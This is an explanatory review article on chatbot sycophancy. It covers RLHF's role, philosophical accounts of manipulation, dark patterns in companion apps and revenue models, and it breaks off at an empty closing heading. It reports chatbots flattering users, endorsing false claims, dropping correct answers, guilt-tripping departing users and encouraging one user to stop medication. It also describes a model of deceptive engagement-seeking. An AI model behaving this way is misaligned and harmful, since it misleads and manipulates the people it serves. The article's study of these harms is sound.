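# Deferential chatbots, emotional manipulation and revenue: what academic studies have warned about

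## Deferential chatbots and how their makers earn money

Chatbots are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. Most current ones, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of what a user types. Deference, which researchers usually call sycophancy, is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Some researchers warn that firms could profit from this tendency by using emotional appeals, targeted at individual users, to keep them talking or get them to spend money.

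The word "sycophancy" describes human behavior and fits machines imperfectly. A human flatterer usually wants something, such as a promotion or a favor. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) argues that a language model's deference comes instead from its training data, the objectives its developers optimize and their design choices. Any commercial motive behind it therefore belongs to the firm. A chatbot's flattery also normally reaches one person alone, whereas flattery in a meeting has witnesses who may show that they doubt it.

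### Forms of deference

The plainest form of deference is agreement with a false claim. For example, a user writes, "I'm fairly sure antibiotics clear up a cold faster," and the chatbot replies that a short course should help. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured the effect by adding a hesitant wrong guess to factual questions, which cut one model's accuracy by up to 27%. A wrong answer alone does not prove deference, since the model may not know the right one. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore counts only questions that the model answers correctly when the user offers no opinion.

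A chatbot may also drop a correct answer when challenged. For example, it might say that the capital of Australia is Canberra, then apologize and change its answer to Sydney when the user replies, "I don't think that's right," without offering any new information. Claude 1.3, one of the models that Sharma and colleagues tested, wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. But changing an answer is sometimes right, and some headline figures include both good and bad changes. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, cites a widely repeated rate of 58% from a test called SycEval, which counted changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. The models in that test are now old.

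Chatbots can also praise weak work. A user who shares a flat, clichéd poem and mentions having written it might be told it is "a luminous meditation on loss." To isolate this effect, Sharma and colleagues asked for comments on the same poems, arguments and mathematical solutions several times, changing only what the user said about them. The comments were more positive when the user said they liked the text or had written it, and more negative when the user said they disliked it.

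Social sycophancy, the form that matters most for emotional influence, means affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image rather than agreeing with a factual claim. For example, a user confesses to having read a partner's private messages out of insecurity and asks whether that was so bad. The chatbot answers that the feelings are valid and that wanting honesty shows how much the user cares, which can't be checked against a fact. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, define the behavior using the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the positive self-image a person tries to maintain in an interaction. A chatbot can protect face excessively by endorsing what the user did, avoiding correction and firm advice when the user needs them, or accepting a doubtful premise. In one of their examples, a longboarder who has nearly been hit by a car asks how to become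 more fearless. A chatbot that replies with a list of confidence tips accepts the premise that less fear would be a good thing.

When a question has no correct answer, researchers need another way to measure deference. Cheng and colleagues compared models' responses with human advice and with the verdicts of an online forum. In 42% of the cases where the forum had judged someone at fault, the models cleared that person. Researchers can also describe the same quarrel to a model from each side in turn. A model that finds both parties in the right has contradicted itself, which *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation.

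Comforting a user does not by itself make a chatbot deferential, let alone manipulative. Many tests have combined warmth and deference, but Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) score them separately in *FIGS*. In their example, a team lead is angry that a colleague missed a deadline and suspects sabotage. A good reply acknowledges the frustration but points out that a missed deadline does not prove intent. A reply that endorses the suspicion is deferential even if its tone is cool. In simulated conversations, the eight widely used models they tested tended to give in under sustained pressure, or to turn cold and dismissive when instructed to put accuracy first.

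### How preference training can reward agreement

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from curated examples of requests and good answers. Preference training usually follows, and adjusts the model so that it produces answers people rate highly. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works like this:

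1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one.
2. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score that predicts how much people would like it.
3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

In this procedure, an answer's truth affects its score only as far as the raters notice and care about it. If they tend to like being agreed with, answers that agree with them score higher.

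Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a mild taste among raters can become a strong habit in a chatbot. The usual reward model sets its scores *r* so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose, for illustration, that raters choose an answer that agrees with a user's mistake over one that corrects it 60% of the time. The odds are then 1.5 to 1, and the agreeing answer scores higher by the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. In the idealized version of the training step, training multiplies each answer's probability in proportion to e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the developers push toward high scores. Each unit of β therefore multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. A chatbot that agreed with the mistake 20% of the time before training would do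 so 27% of the time at β = 1 and about 65% of the time at β = 5, with no change in the raters' preferences. If the raters had preferred the correction by the same margin, agreement would fall to about 3% at β = 5.

To test whether real reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief or challenge to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave correction the higher average score on most prompts, but favored agreement on roughly 30% to 40%. Choosing the top-scoring answer from larger batches made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Preference training can therefore reduce deference as well as increase it.

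Raters might favor agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request also rates the answer. They did not test this, but it is relevant to firms that train chatbots on their own users' ratings.

### From the first explanation to newer evidence

Researchers have suspected for several years that human ratings make chatbots deferential. In 2022 Perez and colleagues, working largely at Anthropic, which makes Claude, showed that models trained with human feedback tended to echo the opinions of users who introduced themselves as holding a certain view. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested five assistants and analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared, estimating how well each of 23 features predicted the rater's choice. Matching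 the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, but no single feature changed the probability that a rater would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points, and the raters also rewarded truthfulness. When the researchers optimized answers against Anthropic's reward model, some kinds of deference rose and others fell.

Later accounts often turned this into the simpler, firmer claim that people like flattery, so training produces chatbots that flatter. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 complicate that claim.

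In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) reexamined raters' choices, separating warranted agreement from unwarranted. In the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred answer was the more validating one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9%; the rest were ties. Two other datasets showed smaller gaps, and much of the preference for validation occurred where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favored the more validating answer by 23 points. Paid or recruited raters showed far less of this preference, and in one dataset slightly preferred the less validating answer. The Chatbot Arena result deserves more weight than its share of the data suggests,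 because emotional appeals would operate in personal matters. The study examined only the ratings and did not train a chatbot on them.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined at which stage of training deference appears. They took three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each training stage, and ran three tests of deference on every copy. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, each model already showed at least 92% of the deference it would show after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The example answers used in fine-tuning were about as deferential as the preference data and 7 to 43 times as numerous.

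This weakens the case that preference training causes deference, but does not rule it out. All three models are far smaller than those behind the leading products. Other language models that had been through preference training also wrote a sizable portion of the fine-tuning examples, so raters' tastes may have influenced the results indirectly. Still, if deference comes largely from the examples that developers select, it owes more to the firm's decisions, and less to what users want, than the older explanation implied.

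Machines now do some of the rating as well, and the developer's instructions matter here too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and empathy. Its criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views and penalized answers that challenged them, though nobody had asked for that. A small model trained on criteria that stressed such a value gave unwarranted agreement in 39.9% of its answers on average, compared with 36.9% when the criteria stressed the opposite value. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked 20 values likely to show it. Results for 20 values chosen at random were mixed.

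### How deferential current models are

Deference is still widespread among chatbots, though how much of it researchers measure depends heavily on the test. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 102 models from 17 companies 60 opening messages about economic and social decisions, each stating which way the user was leaning. Every model offered more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, and the researchers found no significant trend in this imbalance since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that deference in Google's Gemini models rose from generation 2.0 to 2.5, then fell in 3.0 to roughly its earlier level.

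Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a stricter criterion, counting only cases where a model failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged. On messages written to invite such failures, the rates for 14 models ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. A model can evidently favor its user's side when listing arguments and still almost never endorse something false. The range also shows that heavy deference is avoidable.

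The same study is directly relevant to targeting, because placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised unwarranted agreement in all 14 models, by seven percentage points on average and by 21 points in the most sensitive one. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users were synthetic, so the figures measure how models react to personal information, not how often this happens in actual products.

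### Companion apps and general assistants

Nearly all of these measurements concern models built for general use. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a tool for writing, programming, looking things up and much else. A companion app is a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika lets users create a companion and choose its name and appearance, while Character.ai offers conversations with a large range of characters, many of them made by other users. A companion app sells a relationship, which in a general assistant is a by-product of getting something done. Its customers want some affirmation, so it is harder to say when affirmation becomes excessive.

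People take private troubles to general assistants as well as to companion apps. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which personal advice and support was the most frequent use of language models, and Conlon and Schwardmann report that ChatGPT had reached a billion weekly users by 2026. Deference in general assistants could therefore affect many people even if it affects only a small share of users, while companion apps may have stronger effects on a smaller group.

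### What each source of revenue depends on

Yang and colleagues write that developers "tend to benefit from the increased user engagement of sycophantic models," but they do not test this claim. Engagement means measured use of a product, such as minutes spent, messages sent or return visits. Whether engagement brings in money depends on what the firm charges for.

With a subscription, the user pays a fixed fee, usually monthly, and revenue depends on renewal. Extra conversation earns nothing directly and uses computing power, so in narrow accounting terms the ideal subscriber pays every month and seldom writes. The firm needs low churn, which is the share of customers who stop paying in a given period. If churn is steady, the total revenue the firm can expect from a customer, called lifetime value, is roughly the monthly price divided by the monthly churn rate. For example, at $20 a month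 and 10% churn, lifetime value is $200. Cutting churn to 8% raises it to $250, even if no one sends more messages. Time spent chatting matters here only if people who talk more, or feel more attached, are also more likely to start paying or to renew.

A companion app can earn money from in-app purchases, which are separate payments for things such as avatar clothes, virtual gifts or access to more intimate features. This revenue depends on how often users buy and how much they spend. Some apps sell credits that conversation uses up, so the more users talk, the sooner they must pay again to continue.

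Of the ways chatbot makers earn money, advertising is most directly tied to the time users spend with the product. Advertisers pay when users see or click an ad, and longer or more frequent conversations create more opportunities for both. A user who pays nothing can still generate revenue by returning. The form of the ad also matters, since a paid suggestion within an answer works differently from a banner beside it.

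A firm that earns commission takes a share of the price when a user buys another business's product through its chatbot. An hour of talk that ends without a sale earns nothing, while a two-minute exchange that ends in an expensive booking earns a good deal. The firm therefore has a commercial interest in the user trusting the chatbot when choosing what to buy.

A firm can combine several sources of revenue, for example by showing advertisements to free users and charging others a subscription. Makers of general assistants also sell other businesses access to their models, commonly at a price per unit of text. A companion app that buys such access pays more as its users talk more, and has to recover that cost from renewals, purchases or advertisements.

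## When emotional influence becomes manipulation

Emotional manipulation influences people by exploiting their feelings rather than giving them reasons. Philosophers disagree about what "exploiting" involves, but they describe related forms of influence similarly. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) count an influence as rational persuasion if it openly offers someone reasons they can evaluate or an incentive they can refuse. Coercion leaves a person no acceptable alternative, and deception causes them to hold a false belief.

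Suppose a subscriber to a companion app is about to cancel. Listing what the subscription includes or offering a lower price would be persuasion. Threatening to publish the subscriber's intimate messages would be coercion, and falsely warning that canceling permanently erases the companion would be deception. If the companion instead says, "I thought I mattered to you," many people would call it manipulation, even though the sentence gives no reason to pay, removes no option and may not mislead a subscriber who knows that a program produced it.

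Not every influence outside those three categories seems manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the examples of dressing up for a job interview and showing someone a graphic picture of a smoker's lungs that tells them nothing new. A definition of manipulation therefore has to separate acceptable appeals to emotion from manipulative ones.

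### Three accounts of manipulation

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives the example of a health assistant that draws on a user's purchase history and responds, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." Whether this is manipulation depends on the account of manipulation one adopts.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people in ways they are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Someone who notices an attempt at influence can weigh it like any other fact, but someone who does not notice it loses some control over the decision. In one of their examples, friends tempt a martini lover who ought not to drink by parading martinis in plain view. This leads to a bad decision but is not manipulation, because the attempt is open. Other friends manipulate the martini lover into a good decision by quietly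 sharing articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that the martini lover worries about weight and will see them. Exploiting a weakness, or targeting one person's particular weaknesses, makes the influence more effective and more worrying, but influence only has to be hidden to count as manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that experts draw a similar distinction between honest argument and influence that works without a person's full awareness or understanding.

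The shaming message is hardly hidden, so under this account it would be manipulation only if something else about it were hidden, such as a deal between the assistant's maker and a rival restaurant. That is awkward for anyone who regards guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure as typical manipulation, since their targets usually notice them. Susser and colleagues accept that such tactics are not manipulation when the target notices them. They argue that people who know someone is using guilt to influence them either cannot resist, and so have been coerced, or can resist but give in for bad reasons.

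A second group of accounts defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reasoning or exploits its weaknesses. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for example, defines harmful manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason, with deception as a special case. Read strictly, "circumventing" covers little beyond subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine it, but a loose reading includes wearing a suit to a job interview. The philosopher Robert Noggle avoids both extremes by defining manipulation as an attempt to give someone false beliefs, draw their attention away from what matters for the choice, or provoke emotions that don't fit the situation.

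On Noggle's version, the shaming message is manipulative if one bad meal does not warrant shame. This matches ordinary judgments about guilt trips, but philosophers disagree over whether the manipulator's own opinion or an objective standard determines how much guilt or attachment a situation warrants. Nagging is also hard to explain this way, because it can wear people down without giving them any false belief or misplaced emotion. Some philosophers therefore treat pressure that falls short of coercion as a separate form of manipulation.

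The third account, from Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* (2021), concerns how the influencer chooses a method. On this account, a manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, without caring whether that method shows the person any reasons there may be for doing so. Klenk first called this carelessness and later indifference. The indifference is to reasons, not to the person's welfare, so parents who trick a small child into going to bed may care deeply about the child and still meet both conditions. The shaming message is manipulative if its maker chose the wording because shame changes what people order, and would have chosen it whether or not it helped the user see what was wrong with the meal. A message about the meal's salt content and the user's blood pressure, chosen because it explains the problem, would not be manipulative.

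This account covers both open and hidden influence, but it also covers a good deal of harmless behavior. Klenk accepts this and treats "manipulation" as a morally neutral word, so whether a given case is wrong remains a separate question.

### Dark patterns and relationships with chatbots

Designers use the term "dark pattern" for a design that steers users into choices that serve the firm at the expense of the users' own interests or autonomy. Examples include a countdown timer that hurries a purchase and an extra item that a website adds to the shopping cart without being asked. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term for tricks on websites, and researchers have since applied it to games, social networks and, most recently, chatbots.

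*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report from the Washington civil liberties group the Center for Democracy & Technology, draws on existing research to list 37 dark patterns that could occur in chatbots. It sorts them into five groups: exploiting users' data, misleading users, prolonging their use, simulating social and emotional connection, and pressing them to spend. Deference counts as misleading users, because a chatbot that mirrors their views gives them a slanted picture. The report uses "dark pattern" more broadly than consumer law does, and includes patterns that no designer intended.

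Some of the patterns are ordinary interface tricks with an emotional element. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative 'Dark Patterns' of AI Chatbots*, a news report on the study, describes a companion app called Cute AI that shows departing users a plea to stay and two buttons, "no problem" and "still leave cruelly." Other patterns exist only in conversation, such as a follow-up question at the end of every answer. Joshi and colleagues illustrate their patterns with real products but describe the effects on users as hypothetical. Luria told 404 Media that dark patterns affect users' interactions with all the major chatbots. A taxonomy built from earlier literature can support the claim that such patterns occur, but it can't be used to estimate how often they occur or how well they work.

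*Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, a 2026 workshop paper by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, narrows the idea to designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act in the product's interests and not their own. The researchers drew on interviews and diaries from people in romantic relationships with chatbots, the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's test conversations with Character.ai personas. They found seven patterns: chatbots picked quarrels, discouraged other relationships, manufactured intimacy, coaxed users to continue, asked users to look after them, validated users excessively and made users doubt their own judgment.

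Each pattern relies on a habit that serves people well among friends. When a partner accuses someone of not really loving them, that person wants to repair the relationship, and the same accusation from a chatbot can prompt the same wish. The paper's most direct evidence of a link to revenue is one user's explanation that arguments quickly used up the free conversation limit, "and then you have to pay." For most of the other patterns, Hiniker and colleagues describe how a firm could make money but do not show that any firm does.

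Excessive validation is only one of the seven categories, and a chatbot that picks quarrels is the opposite of deferential, so a firm could manipulate its customers' emotions without flattering them. The categories also overlap. Under "gaslighting," Hiniker and colleagues include a Character.ai persona that encouraged a user to stop taking medication for a mental health disorder. The user had just complained about the medication and wished they didn't need it, so the reply looks at least as much like dangerous agreement as an attempt to undermine the user's judgment.

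Their definition also requires that the user end up serving the product's interests instead of their own, a condition missing from the three philosophical accounts. Under Susser and colleagues' account, the friends who share articles about calories are manipulating, but an app that did the same for the user's benefit would not be using a relationship-based deceptive pattern.

### Hard cases

The three accounts agree about many crude tricks and diverge on the cases that matter most for deferential chatbots.

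| Case | Hidden influence | Exploited weakness (Noggle's version) | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true compliment that also raises usage | Manipulation if the firm hides that purpose | Usually not, since the pleasure fits the facts | Manipulation if the firm chose it only for its effect on usage |
| A user who knows the chatbot is a machine and is moved anyway | Not manipulation if the user also sees what the appeal is for | Manipulation if the feeling does not fit the situation | Manipulation if the appeal ignores the user's reasons |
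| A user who asks for flattery | Not manipulation | Not manipulation while the user treats it as a performance | Manipulation, though possibly harmless |
| A manipulative reply that no designer intended | Not manipulation | Not manipulation, unless one drops the requirement of intent | Manipulation if the reply serves a function in the product |

Suppose a user shares a short story with a strong opening. The chatbot praises the opening, and the user, encouraged, stays for another hour. On Noggle's account this is not manipulation, because the user's belief about the opening is true and the pride is deserved. The same praise could be manipulative if it came just as the user moved to cancel a subscription, because it may draw attention away from whether the subscription is worth its price. For Klenk, the answer depends on which behavior the firm was aiming at. Praise for the opening gives the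 user a reason to think well of the story, but little reason to keep paying for the chatbot. If the firm favors praise because it prolongs use, and does not care whether users see any reason to stay, the compliment is manipulative even though it is true.

According to a theory in social psychology, ingratiation often succeeds only if the flatterer hides having adjusted an opinion to please. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) start from this theory in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*. They showed seven models 200 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, first as the story of an unnamed narrator and then as the user's own. When addressing the user directly, the models left out between 27.7% and 46.3% of the criticisms they had made of the narrator. Changes toward harsher judgment were much rarer, so random variation cannot explain the gap.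 The wording may explain part of it, because only the version about the narrator asked for an evaluation. The experiment shows a hidden adjustment, which is relevant to the account of Susser and colleagues, but it does not show whether anyone intended it or profits from it.

If a user already knows that the chatbot is a machine, it is unclear what else must be hidden for its influence to count as manipulation. The user may still not know why the program produces the kinds of sentences it does, but some users know that too. One participant in the research by Hiniker and colleagues complained to ChatGPT that its charm was tempting them to resubscribe. Susser and colleagues would have to say that this person yielded to open temptation, like the martini lover. Another participant had a companion that would suddenly plead, "Don't abandon me." The user sometimes had the app generate a different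 reply, then felt bad for having ignored what the companion said, despite fully knowing how the product worked. Anyone who thinks that guilt toward a program is misplaced has grounds to call the plea manipulative on Noggle's account.

Klenk argues that the hidden-influence account is wrong in principle here, because it implies that influence stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it. Whether manipulation exists would then depend on how alert the victim is, and educating users could seem a complete remedy. Susser and colleagues partly answer this by distinguishing successful manipulation from a manipulative practice, meaning a strategy that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A firm can engage in such a practice even if some customers notice. But this distinction does not help with an appeal that is visible to everyone and still works, which Joshi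 and colleagues regard as common among chatbots. For such appeals, the accounts that allow for open manipulation are more convincing.

When a user asks for flattery, the influence is about as open as it can be. Someone who types "tell me I'm brilliant, I have an interview in ten minutes" knows what the answer will be and why. Klenk's conditions still seem to apply, because the chatbot's maker has set it up to produce a feeling whether or not the user has reason for it. Calling this manipulation can seem odd, but Klenk uses the word neutrally. The request covers encouragement before an interview. It does not cover flattery designed to sell the user a more expensive plan, or the same tone a week later when the user wants an honest opinion of a business idea. A user who starts to believe the flattery has acquired a false belief, and on Noggle's version it is again an open question whether the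 chatbot is manipulating them.

### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Many definitions of manipulation include a word that implies intent, such as "deliberately" or "attempt." Susser and colleagues require that someone intend the influence to stay hidden. One objection to calling chatbots manipulative is that if a language model has no intentions, it cannot manipulate anyone, and a reply that makes a user feel guilty is an unfortunate output, like a factual error.

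Even human manipulation may require less intention than the objection assumes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem manipulative and make the relatives feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend to cause guilt. Marcia Baron, another philosopher, argues that aiming to get someone to do what one wants, while being reckless about the means, is enough for manipulation.

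A firm can meet Baron's standard. Suppose a firm tests two versions of a companion app and releases the one whose subscribers renew more often. Nobody at the firm reads the conversations or notices that this version makes people feel guilty about leaving. The firm intended to increase renewals but took no care over how the app did so. It also meets Klenk's two conditions, and this doesn't require assuming that the model has a mind. Joshi and colleagues add that the prevalence of dark patterns differs between platforms, which suggests that these patterns often depend on design decisions, even when a particular reply surprises the designers.

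Another reply is that the purpose lies in the training target, the quantity a model is trained to increase. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes manipulation as covert optimization for an objective that the user does not know about and has not consented to. A chatbot that presents itself as helping, while its training rewards upselling or retention, fits that description whatever goes on inside the model. *Rethinking Manipulation*, an essay on Klenk's account, similarly argues that a website's design can serve a function even if no individual intended the result.

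Some philosophers still reserve the word "manipulation" for beings with intentions and call other cases "manipulation-like." The effect on the user is the same under either name, so the remaining dispute is mainly over who bears responsibility. Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against manipulation than people ordinarily apply to one another.

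The appeal to function has a limit, because a reply has a function only if some process selected it for its effects. If a model once produces a guilt-inducing line because its training text included many romance novels, it has only reproduced a common phrase. Preference training does select replies for an effect, but that effect is a rater's approval, not a customer's decision to renew. Deference learned by imitating example answers, as much of it was in the small models that Yang and colleagues examined, may have no commercial function. Showing that a firm's chatbot flatters customers to retain them therefore requires evidence of what the firm measured and rewarded when it chose among versions, which transcripts alone cannot provide.

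## The argument that deference can be turned into revenue

Researchers' warnings about flattery and profit differ on whether anyone has to intend the result. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) write that chatbots can tailor messages using data about a person's psychology and behavior, which raises "the possibility of targeted emotional appeals used to engage users or increase monetization." They call sycophancy "a related concern," because a chatbot that mirrors users' beliefs or flatters them may please them at first but later distort their beliefs and their trust in the brand.

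This passage comes from the paper's review of earlier research, and the paper's five studies do not test the possibility it raises. They examine what happens when someone says goodbye to a chatbot. The researchers counted the emotional messages that companion apps sent at that moment and measured whether such messages kept people chatting. They did not test messages tailored to each person's psychology, compare flattering chatbots with candid ones or track what people spent, so the studies do not show that targeted flattery makes money.

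In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe an incentive toward deference that can exist without any plan to manipulate users. Participants trusted deferential models more and said they would be more willing to use them again. The researchers conclude that such preferences create "perverse incentives" for people to rely on deferential models and for training to favor deference. They add that developers have little reason to curb a behavior that encourages adoption and engagement. They infer this last point from participants' responses, as the study contains no data on firms' revenue or decisions.

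In a harsher critique, *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that companion apps sell "friendship-as-a-service" to lonely people and profit from prolonging the loneliness they claim to relieve. Muldoon and Parke call this the engagement–wellbeing paradox. They also describe "emotional upselling loops," in which an app deepens a user's attachment to sell extras. In one example, a companion sends an unrequested voice message that the user must pay to hear, with a note that sending it feels "a bit intimate." Muldoon and Parke treat deference in these apps as a deliberate design choice, but their article is theoretical and offers no internal company evidence for this. They concede that a firm's interests partly coincide with its users', and they exclude general assistants because the financial incentives behind those differ markedly.

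### Five premises

Taken together, these warnings rest on five premises:

1. Users favor deferential chatbots and return to them.
2. More use of a chatbot, or more trust in it, brings its maker more money.
3. A chatbot can tell which users are emotionally receptive, and adapt what it writes to them.
4. Unless something restrains them, firms will take advantage of this, or training will have the same effect without anyone intending it.
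5. The resulting influence goes against users' interests.

The first three premises are enough to show that firms *could* use deference for profitable emotional appeals. If people return to a chatbot that flatters them, their return is worth money, and the chatbot can identify which users to flatter, then a firm has both the means and a motive. This conclusion is modest, because it would hold even if no firm had ever tried it.

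To say that firms *will* turn deference into revenue is to predict how they or their training methods will behave. A firm might forgo the money out of principle or fear of the law, or might never notice the opportunity. But even if executives never wanted flattery, training might still produce it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has said that the signals it uses to reward answers in training include whether users like them, alongside correctness and safety. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that warmth in chatbots is often designed while deference may emerge from training, and that firms can foresee the effects of both. Instructions also affect how models behave. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models used glowing language for sponsored products when told to persuade, but not when told only to include them.

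A firm can profit from misleading people without making them worse off, so whether the practice is wrong is a separate question. *Sweet Little Lies* (2026) models an emotional-support chatbot that benefits when users talk to it and can misreport how they are feeling. Its best strategy is to tell users they need support whenever they do, and sometimes when they are fine. In an invented example, a user needs support on 20 days out of 100 and will talk whenever a message saying so is at least 50% likely to be right. The chatbot can send that message on those 20 days and on 20 others, and the user will respond every time. If the user required 80% reliability, the chatbot could send only five false messages.

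In the model, this deception can increase engagement without reducing the user's payoff, although trust may erode if users find out. Showing that it harms users therefore requires separate evidence about their welfare. People who think hidden influence wrongs users even when it doesn't harm them could condemn the practice without that evidence.

### When more use brings in more money

Suppose a hypothetical companion app costs $10 a month and loses 10% of its subscribers every month. The average subscriber pays for 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/0.10 = 10 months, so lifetime value is $100. If flattery makes subscribers happier to stay and monthly churn falls to 8%, lifetime value rises to $125, but if it irritates them and churn rises to 12%, lifetime value falls to about $83.

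An app funded by advertising earns more when users chat for longer, as well as when fewer of them leave. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about $0.03 per hour of use through subscriptions, and could earn five times as much with advertising like that on social media. At $0.15 an hour, someone who chats for 20 hours a month brings in $3 a month, or an average of $30 before leaving if churn is 10%. The table compares the two apps when emotional appeals lengthen conversations by a quarter.

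| Illustrative case | Lifetime value, subscription app | Lifetime value, advertising-funded app |
|---|---|---|
| No appeals: 20 hours a month, 10% churn | $100 | $30 |
| Users stay gladly: 25 hours, 8% churn | $125 | $47 |
| Users stay reluctantly: 25 hours, 12% churn | $83 | $31 |

Both firms gain when users are glad to stay. When users stay reluctantly, the subscription firm loses $17 per customer, while the advertising-funded firm comes out slightly ahead because advertisers pay for users' time whether or not they want to be there. In this example, a fifth more conversation is enough to make up for the advertising-funded firm's higher churn, but no amount of extra conversation would make up for the subscription firm's.

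In practice, longer use does not seem to guarantee loyalty. De Freitas and colleagues note that many companion apps have sessions comparable in length to those on gaming platforms, yet lose many of their users over time. In their experiments, the farewell messages that prolonged chats also made people more inclined to leave the app for good. They still write that advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases all benefit from longer engagement, which is too broad a claim for flat subscriptions.

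*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes limits on free conversation as one way companion apps are starting to make money from interaction itself. With such a limit, even a firm that sells subscriptions can profit from a conversation the user would rather have ended.

The same arithmetic shows why targeting would be valuable. Suppose flattery lowers churn to 8% among half of the subscribers to the $10 app and raises it to 12% among the other half. Flattering everyone gives an average lifetime value of about $104, compared with $100 for flattering no one. Flattering only the receptive half gives $112.50, so most of the possible gain depends on identifying who is receptive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed that chatbots become more agreeable when they have a profile of the user, but this is not yet targeting of that kind, because the firm would need to know which users will renew as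 a result.

### What company accounts show

Companies seldom publish figures detailed enough to test any of this, but MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, did so in a draft listing document for the Hong Kong stock exchange. In 2024 its companion app Talkie, called Xingye in China, took in $14.6 million from advertising, $4.0 million from subscriptions and $0.9 million from in-app top-ups. Advertising thus supplied three-quarters of Talkie's income, although Muldoon and Parke wrote that it was not yet a main source of income for companion apps.

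They also expected companion apps to move from subscriptions toward advertising, which social media had already relied on. Talkie has been moving the other way. Between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, its subscription revenue more than doubled, from $2.9 million to $6.6 million, while its advertising revenue grew by 13%, to $11.2 million. A firm with both kinds of revenue earns money from users' time and their loyalty, and would have to weigh one against the other when deciding how hard to press users to stay.

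MiniMax attributes the growth in its consumer revenue over that period partly to "higher user engagement." This is the closest the document comes to direct support for the premise that more use brings more money, but it is weak evidence. The company also credits customers' greater willingness to pay and new products, including a video generator that brought in almost half of consumer revenue in 2025. Its average number of monthly users nearly doubled as well, so revenue could have grown without anyone using the products more. The accounts also do not link any of the revenue to how agreeable Talkie's characters are.

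Revenue can also come from practices that have nothing to do with affection. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, found that four of them, including Replika, did not make it clear how to cancel a subscription. Every app evaluated used a virtual currency, which makes it harder for users to see how much real money they are spending and can leave small balances that tempt them to come back. Low churn might therefore mean that subscribers are fond of their companion, or that they don't know how to cancel.

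Chat logs also don't clearly show what keeps people talking. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest as after other messages. If the romance caused the extra conversation, it would be worth money to an advertising-funded app. But people who are already absorbed in a chat may be more likely both to write about love and to keep writing, and the correlation can't separate these two explanations. A firm could do so by randomly assigning users to more and less deferential versions and comparing how much they later spend.

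### Economic objections

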